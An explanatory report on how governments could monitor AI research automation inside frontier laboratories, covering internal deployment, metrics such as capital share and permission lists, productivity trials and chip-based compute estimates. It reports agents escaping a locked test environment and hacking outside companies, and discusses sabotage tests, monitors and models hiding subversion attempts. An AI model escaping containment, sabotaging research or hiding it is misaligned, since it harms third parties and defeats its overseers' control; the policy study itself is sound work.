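# Government monitoring of progress inside AI laboratories that expect human-level AI within a few years

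## Why progress inside AI laboratories is hard to see from outside

Governments that monitor AI progress try to find out how capable the most advanced AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In practice, this concerns a few frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Leaders of several of these companies expect human-level AI within a few years, meaning roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though their exact definitions differ. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also set the company a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites this goal as an example of how companies intend to use AI internally. Most of the evidence needed to judge such forecasts is on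 the companies' own servers.

### Between two releases

Most people know a laboratory by the models it releases to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with company data up to May 2026, divides the work between releases into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, deciding what to try next). Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first. If it works, they build it into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it does its tasks well. The company then tests the model for ability and danger, trains it further to correct problems the tests found, and gives it to its own staff to use. These stages overlap, and many ideas never reach a product.

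All of this uses compute, the computing work of training or running a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, that required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take just under four months.

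Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the company ever sells the model. One example is an Anthropic engineer using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, on Anthropic's unpublished code. The systems staff use may differ a good deal from those customers get. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer has, such as changing experimental code or launching a training run.

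AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. Anthropic gives an example from its own computing cluster, where a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little instruction. Claude tested one setting after another until it had traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two or three days.

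In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models. The company would use that method to train the model's successor, which, being better at the job, would find a cheaper method still. Anthropic uses the term only for the complete version, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. AI systems already help to build their successors, but people are still involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

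### What a release leaves out

An AI company usually releases a model after its staff have been using it for a while, with restrictions added, and may not release it at all. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams on how much more they produced with a preview of Claude Mythos. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company announced on 7 April that Mythos, still unreleased, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades.

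By November, employees were worried enough about the gap between released and unreleased models to talk to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that both companies have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. The sources are unnamed and give no measurement, so "far more powerful" could mean many things, and people who fear a release have some reason to stress the gap.

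Still, some of what the unreleased models have produced is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show the minimum that the unreleased models can do, but not how large the gap is between them and the public models. To measure that gap, someone with access to both would have to run the same tests on each.

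Anyone can study a model that is on sale. Users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Internal use generates none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, so outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them, though they may also learn from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Internal systems are also hard to count, because a company can retrain them, connect them to one another and copy them continuously. There may be no clear date when a new model comes into existence.

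Mills reports that some people at the two companies would go further and keep future frontier models for internal use only. Public releases, on which most outside estimates of progress depend, would then stop while the work continued. OpenAI said in response to her story that new safety requirements could slow its releases. This would have a similar but milder effect, because a company that is more careful about releasing models reveals less about what it has.

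Insiders and outsiders can disagree about whether progress is speeding up. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking put the Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Different tests may explain the discrepancy, but that is hard to confirm from outside.

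### Why a government would want to know early

Safety rules that first apply when an AI product goes on sale may come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials must know when to step in before companies have systems that can automate AI research. If officials cannot see development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone in government knew it existed. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects everything the public later sees. When a company uses its best models for AI research, that choice helps determine which products exist next year and how soon they arrive.

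The case is more concrete for defence, where Mythos has already provided an example. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the hard part of cyber defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them in time. Officials who protect public networks would want to know about such an ability while only one company has it.

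Labour policy is a weaker but still valid reason for governments to monitor AI laboratories. Laboratory staff get the strongest models before any other workforce, so their jobs give some early indication of how AI could change other work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. A labour ministry could not infer national employment from that figure, because programmers at an AI company are very untypical workers, but it could start asking which occupations resemble theirs.

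In the most worrying scenarios that IFP considers, jumps in capability as large as the one Mythos brought would arrive every week or every day. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and the think tank concedes that full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. It also worries that if serious harm appears and no one has prepared, the public will demand action and may get something crude, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres.

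### Doubts about building on a forecast

None of this will persuade people who think the forecasts themselves are the problem. David Karpf, who writes on technology and politics, grants in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders are sincere, but replies that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to believe them. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the forecasts as a bid for authority, based on a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. If these critics are right, a monitoring system designed around the companies' dates would use scarce public expertise on an event that may never come, and would let the companies decide what the public worries about.

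A second danger is that the monitoring system works and somebody misuses it. A register of every large training run would also give officials a list of research they could halt. IFP favours more transparency but says any new policy must not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology", which society will absorb as it absorbed earlier ones. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, they argue that if AI is normal in this sense, drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters worse.

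In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the cruder charge that the warnings are a corporate plot. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. These points answer that charge fairly well but do much less to answer Karpf, because honest and independent people can share a mistaken forecast, and the survey result concerns how dangerous AI might be rather than how fast it is moving.

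The sceptics themselves offer a better answer to the objection. In the same summary, Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal, and modest monitoring does that whether or not they are right. If research automation stalls, which Anthropic lists as one of three possible futures but thinks unlikely, a government that has been monitoring the laboratories will know. The objection still applies to expensive or coercive schemes justified only by a predicted date.

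### How the proposal moved indoors

The idea that governments should monitor AI is older than the current forecasts of human-level AI, and at first it did not extend to work inside laboratories. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to show change. Nearly all their material was public: scores on standard tests, counts of research papers, audits of products on the market such as facial recognition, and the use of AI for particular tasks in the economy, as a guide to changes in people's jobs.

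They did recognize that large concentrations of compute could reveal early on who was likely to build powerful systems. But in a footnote they ruled out access to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the information gap would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and hurried lawmaking would follow. According to Axios, the Mythos announcement in April 2026 jolted the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, which is close to the surprise they predicted.

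Three years after that first paper, Kolt and colleagues proposed the kind of reporting that the footnote had ruled out. Developers would tell the government about current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data, model design and training goals. Only officials would receive this information. Findings about risks and accidents would also go to independent experts and to other developers that reported too. The agency receiving the reports would need to be impartial, keep secrets, understand the reports and have the authority to act on them.

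The 2024 paper acknowledges that companies might misreport, by accident or on purpose, and that a duty to disclose test results might discourage them from testing thoroughly. Its categories have no separate entry for how much of a laboratory's own research its models perform. That omission is understandable for 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

By the summer of 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro were arguing in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that "we need direct evidence from within AI companies". Clark, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that laboratory employees published on 28 July. An early version had 1,171 signatures, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and IFP later counted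 over 1,300.

The signatories state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting how fast frontier AI, and above all automated AI research, advances. The signatories want the means to slow development but do not demand that anyone slow down yet, as The Decoder explains in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

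The letter provides little evidence. IFP observes that it offers no specific justification for its claims, and that judging them will take more than open letters and companies' private studies. The signatories want to build on existing work to monitor model releases, but the acceleration they fear would happen before any release. Nobody can control the pace of progress they cannot measure, and Anthropic concedes that rivals would find it hard to measure each other's progress because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

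### From a fact to a judgement

Before an official can act on a development inside a company, someone has to record it, report it and check the report. Suppose a laboratory's models begin to choose which experiments to run, and the researchers gradually stop overruling them. Someone must record this change, perhaps by tracking how often staff reject the models' choices, and a company that keeps no such record has nothing to hand over. The information must then leave the company in a report, which the law may require, the company may agree to provide, or an employee may make on their own initiative. Somebody independent must check the report against the record, and the record against other evidence such as compute use. Finally, an official must judge whether research is now going faster, by how much, and whether that calls for action.

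If any step in this chain fails, the government has to guess at a laboratory's progress, and the first failure tends to come early. A regulator must already have some idea of what systems exist and what they do to demand the right record, but Kwon and Casper note that only oversight could compel a company to disclose that information.

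## What a government would need to measure

It makes more sense for a government to start with the decisions its officials might have to make, such as whether to test a model, warn another agency or limit a training run, and then work out what information they would need. If it asked a laboratory for everything it could, most of the answers would go unread.

Testing requires the least information. The official has to know that a model exists, that staff already use it, and roughly how far it surpasses the models on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that companies report how each internal model relates to their public ones and how it scores on a few tests relevant to AI research. It suggests that they report new scores at every major internal update or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

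To warn another agency, an official needs to know which particular ability a model has gained. People who protect hospital networks, for example, need to know what kind of system the model can now break into, whether it has already done so by accident, and how soon other companies are likely to catch up. They cannot act on the news that its average score has risen by six points.

Limiting a training run is the most drastic step and needs the most evidence. A government would need to know how much compute the run will use, what the company expects the finished model to do, how much of the work AI systems are doing, and whether people are still checking that work. *The Closing Window* proposes, at a minimum, compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. IFP proposes that government and industry agree in advance on thresholds for automated research that poses severe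 risks. If one were crossed, companies would move people and compute into safety work or into deploying existing AI more widely. That plan only works if someone is measuring whatever the thresholds refer to.

A government would need to measure a laboratory's inputs, process and outputs. Inputs are the compute, staff and money that go into research. Process is how the research gets done, and above all whether a person or an AI system does it. Outputs are more capable models, or the same capability for less compute. A government needs to measure all three because a change in any one usually has an ordinary explanation. For example, models may improve faster simply because the company bought more chips.

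Forecasts of runaway progress depend on the returns to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes these returns with a number, *r*. Better AI adds research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. After full automation, if *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress slows. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel out, and above 1 progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and calculates that at such values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Narrowing the large uncertainty in these estimates would require knowing how companies divide their research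 spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI workers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), also led by Alan Chan, is the most detailed attempt so far to list what is worth measuring. It proposes 14 metrics and discusses how a company could collect each one and how each could go wrong.

### What the models can do

The most familiar metric is performance on AI research tasks. A tester gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as fixing software, running a machine-learning experiment, reproducing a published paper or picking the more promising of two ideas, and counts how many it completes. If skilled people have done the same tasks, the tester can also work out the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In 2023 the best systems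 could complete tasks that take people a few seconds. By September 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, they were completing AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

A rise in these scores means that the models could take over more of the research, though a company may be slow to let them. The tests also overstate the models' abilities in some ways, because real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than the test tasks, and tasks taken from public sources may have been in the training data. Scores depend on the software that the tester builds around the model, too. Tests become less useful once models reach the top scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on all of Anthropic's cyber tests by early 2026, so a better model could not score much higher.

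In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide research work into four levels, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. Their report comes from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and thought that evidence from those levels might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

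A related metric compares the performance of AI systems alone, people alone, and teams of both. If the mixed teams still do best, people are contributing something, though experimenters have to specify what the people on those teams were doing. Such comparisons are expensive because they require paying skilled researchers to take the test.

An analyst can also measure progress by fixing a score and tracking how much compute it takes to train a model that reaches it. If last year's methods needed 10^25 operations and this year's need half as many, compute efficiency has doubled. The company can estimate this from models it has already trained with different amounts of compute, though a good estimate may require training a few extra models that it will never use. Analysts often combine efficiency and hardware into one measure, "effective compute", so a laboratory that doubles its efficiency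 and triples the operations it can afford has six times as much effective compute as before.

If AI were speeding up research, one would expect large and sustained gains in efficiency, but those gains could also come from better data or from scale itself. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage looked about four times as large merely because the experimenters used more compute. Efficiency figures also don't show whether the best achievable score is rising. The compute needed to reach 50% on a test can fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

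### Where the chips and the money go

How a company divides its chips' time is as informative as how many chips it has. This distribution of compute is the split between training new models, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. Laboratories already track it closely because compute is expensive and they have to book large training runs months ahead. A classifier could label each job as it enters the cluster.

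If a company's internal inference (running AI models for its own work) grows faster than customer use, AI systems are probably doing more of the research. The comparison is needed because both grow when the company grows. But the internal share would also rise if sales fell, even if nobody changed how they do research, and it could fall if a more efficient model did more work with less computing power. Toner and colleagues suggest a finer measure that separates experiments designed mainly by people from those designed mainly by AI. A company that gives scarce chips to the AI's experiments evidently trusts the AI's judgement.

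Capital share is the simplest figure on the list and needs only the accounts:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100$$

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on research: $6 billion on compute, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on other things. Its capital share, here the fraction of research spending that goes to compute, is 60%. If it spends $12 billion on compute the next year and the same as before on the rest, the share rises to 12/16, or 75%. AI agents would cause this kind of change if they were doing work that the laboratory would otherwise have hired people to do.

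One enormous training run or a shortage of chips would also raise capital share. If the price of compute rose by half in the first year, the laboratory would pay $9 billion for the same work, and its capital share would be 9/13, about 69%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading capital share together with the distribution of compute, which shows whether the extra money went on training or on inference.

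Headcount is easy to get from personnel departments, but it is not a very reliable measure of how far AI has automated research. A fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them. But people may become more valuable just before full automation, because each one directs more machine labour and the remaining human tasks limit the pace of the other work. A laboratory could therefore be hiring eagerly a few months before it needs almost nobody.

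### Who does the research

The most popular process measure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic it has passed 90%, so it can't rise much further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, looks separately at how far companies have handed execution, review and decision-making to AI. It finds that AI agents now do most of the execution and a growing part of the review, while people still set the broad direction and approve the consequential steps. If that is right, a government should now focus most on review and decisions.

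A government could measure how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers would sort what they do into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI agent or checking an agent's work, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each. A shift from doing the research to directing and checking AI systems would be strong evidence of automation, and the time spent checking would also show how much oversight takes place. Staff may well dislike being monitored, and the software would miss anything that happens away from the screen, including thinking. It also cannot distinguish careful review from scrolling. The shares can also change because the company has changed its priorities.

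To track AI use in high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues propose adding a short questionnaire to the company's existing approval process. When managers approve a large training run, a release or a transfer of compute between teams, they would record whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, and whether they adopted its recommendation more or less unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe how it was supervised. Rising figures would mean that automation had reached the top of Toner and colleagues' ladder, and that an AI system's mistake could now do serious damage. However, the answers are subjective, and researchers may not want to admit that a model made the choice for them. The questionnaire also wouldn't show whether the decisions were good.

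Permission lists record what AI systems may do without asking. A list might let an agent edit experimental code freely, require an engineer's approval for changes to production code, and forbid the agent to start a training run. Companies that use agents have to decide these rules anyway, so collecting the metric mostly means writing them down in one place and keeping them current. As more serious actions stop requiring approval, automation is probably rising, and so is the need for supervision. But practice often differs from the written rules. Managers grant exceptions, and an engineer who approves two hundred requests a day is not really reviewing them. A longer list of permitted actions could also be reasonable if the systems have become more reliable than the people they replaced.

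Four further metrics concern whether people would notice if an AI system made a serious mistake or worked against them. A company can tell a model to sabotage research in a sealed environment and count how often its monitors catch the attempt. It can test models for bad tendencies such as cheating, or recheck a random sample of AI-written work and count the defects that reviewers missed. It can also keep a register of real attempts to subvert research. This is the most direct evidence but also the easiest to misread, because an empty register may mean that nothing happened, that nobody was looking, or that the models hid their attempts. Chan and colleagues would be especially worried if AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects rose together.

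None of these process figures translates directly into speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, and the rest proceeds at the old pace, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating 90% of research work makes research as a whole about nine times as fast, and automating 99% makes it about fifty times as fast. On a chart of the share of work automated, the step from 90% to 99% would look minor after years of much larger ones. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating the last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically but hardly show in the metrics. Many of the metrics also record automation that has already happened, so any warning from them may come late.

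### Asking the researchers

The easiest way to find out how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers, and a staff survey is the last of the 14 metrics. The questions might cover how many hours AI saves on each kind of task, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Comparing the safety teams' answers with everyone else's would show which kind of research appears to gain more from AI. The answers could be wrong, though, because people can be very poor judges of how fast they work.

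Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found in a randomised trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

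Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown is specific to the setting they studied, in which experts used that spring's tools on code they knew intimately. Subtracting 40 points from whatever laboratory staff report in late 2026 would be a mistake. Still, experienced people judging their own work got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the newcomers. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the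 trial. Some programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

The experiment gets harder to run as the tools improve. A government that asked a laboratory to repeat it now would have trouble finding people for the control group. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and ones in which everyone does the same assigned tasks.

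Surveys remain possible, but their results depend heavily on the wording. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026 about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for jobs they would not have bothered with before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

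METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual staff. Its own sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. A government would learn more from asking the same people the same questions every few months than from any single answer. If the bias in their answers stays roughly constant, the trend will still be visible.

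### What is missing, and who should see it

The CSET workshop concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was "insufficient for measuring, understanding, and forecasting the trajectory of automated AI R&D". Companies have published a good deal since, but in September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues still found the reporting incomplete and uneven. One problem is that each company picks its own unit. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI counts days of agent work per day of human work, while Anthropic estimates the share of work that Claude leads, and that outsiders cannot convert one into the other. They want CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to set a common minimum standard quickly.

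Toner and colleagues also concluded that better data may not settle the disagreement over how fast AI will progress, because each side can interpret the same evidence to fit its own view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw clumsy software that somebody would soon fix. Workshop participants still wanted the indicators. Those they marked as both valuable and easy to collect included the length of task that models can complete, the pace of research progress and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

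Building on that work, IFP lists five categories of information that it would like to see:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much each additional unit of compute buys
- capabilities specific to AI research, from coding to managing a research team
- each company's own automation, including staffing, compute use, the tasks it delegates and the gap between internal and public models
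- how the company manages the risks of automated research, and any incidents
- "model behavior specifications", the documents that describe the values and rules a company trains its models to follow

Most of this overlaps with Chan and colleagues' metrics. The specifications are a sensible addition because an inspector who finds a model misbehaving needs to know how the company meant it to behave.

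The proposals differ on who should receive this information. Chan and colleagues rate each metric on how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. Their ratings for the seven most relevant metrics follow.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Researcher time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
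| Capital share | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

One proposal is for governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, starting with capital share, the distribution of compute, AI use in high-stakes decisions and attempts at subversion. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing short summaries of, for example, the kinds of task that internal models do, and sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They worry that if one company revealed a large shift of compute towards internal research, its rivals would rush to match it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also calls for reporting standards that protect privacy.

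IFP instead leans toward making most of this information public, so that outside experts can check the trends. It argues that publishing the general technical facts would reveal little, because the leading American and Chinese companies already understand them. It also holds that the public interest in a company's research automation outweighs the commercial objections. Only especially sensitive material, such as a breakthrough that foreign companies lack, might go to the government alone.

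Yet IFP opposes a legal duty to disclose most of these things. It would legally require companies only to disclose their risk management, incidents and model specifications, and to protect whistleblowers. For measures of capability and automation, it relies on employees and industry bodies to persuade companies to publish openly again, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described GPT-3's design and training in detail. IFP says little about why persuasion should be enough, though its position fits its wariness of new regulatory powers and its rule that a policy should have few downsides if the risks never materialise.

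Toner and colleagues make a stronger case for caution. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were quite willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what companies share, and it could oblige everyone to keep reporting a figure that was no longer informative. The share of code written by AI has already saturated, which shows how quickly a measure can stop being useful.

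That is a good reason to let an agency revise the list, but a weak reason to have no compulsory list. Toner and colleagues note that companies may release figures selectively to attract investment, and companies are least likely to volunteer the most sensitive items in the table. A short compulsory list that could be revised, with the figures reported in confidence, would avoid much of the harm that IFP and the workshop feared. But companies would still compile their own figures, and a laboratory that expects a high number to prompt government intervention has a strong reason to report a low one.

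## Counting chips, data centres and training runs

Compute is the easiest input for a government to check from outside, because AI chips, unlike research ideas, are physical objects that can be counted. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*. The chips also need so much electricity and cooling that nobody can run a hundred thousand of them secretly. A government can therefore estimate a laboratory's compute without its help and compare the estimate with what the laboratory reports.

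### From chips to operations

An analyst can estimate the compute behind a model from either the model or the machines. For the model, the usual formula is

$$C = 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10^26 operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those *N* counts only the parameters in use.

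The estimate from the machines needs four numbers:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and a utilisation of 40%. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation the same run would take nearly 39 days.

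Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip does its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers but about half as many on 16-bit numbers. An official who doesn't know the format could therefore misjudge the chip's speed by a factor of two. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed throughout and converts every other chip into "H100-equivalents".

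The two formulas should give the same answer for the same run. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests using this to check what companies report. If the dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability don't fit together, the government knows what to ask about.

### Reports, invoices, sales and satellites

The developer has the best figures on its training runs. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023) sets out a voluntary pilot scheme in which laboratories would report the operations used, the training time, the number, type, location and supplier of the chips, and how the chips were connected. Laboratories would send a first report, ideally a month before training began, and fuller ones later. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme.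 Belfield adds the expected start and end dates, and points out that companies already hold all of this information. They may not want rivals to see it, since it reveals their costs and release dates, which is a reason to report it to the government in confidence.

Even an honest report can mislead if its units are vague. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, but did not make clear whether these figures covered only the computers or the whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the first as much more likely and on that basis estimates about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. If the figures covered whole buildings, the estimate would be just over a million.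 An official could remove most of this uncertainty by asking OpenAI which it meant.

Cloud companies hold a second set of records. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which have to know how many chips each customer uses to bill them. Outsiders have only press reports of total spending, but they can use these to estimate the number of chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI divides this spending by rental prices and estimates that OpenAI was using 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, partly because the analyst has to guess how spending rose within the year.

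Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. The company reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic's data-centre capacity was about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic may have cheaper or less efficient chips, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI may also have misjudged a competitor. The cloud companies' records would settle the question quickly.

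Google, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets of chips, so there may be no outside supplier with a bill to show. Analysts then have to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to its AI laboratory, which explains the wide range for Google DeepMind in the estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Laboratory | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
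|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These ranges show that OpenAI had far more compute than SpaceXAI, but they are too wide to show whether it had more than Google DeepMind.

Sales figures can be used to estimate the total number of AI chips sold worldwide. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's published quarterly revenue among its different chips, then divides each share by the chip's estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model had given 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Other companies' chip sales are harder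 to estimate, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the weakest. Most of the 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two.

Sales figures show how much compute exists but not who uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Some delivered chips are also not yet in use because they lack a building with enough power.

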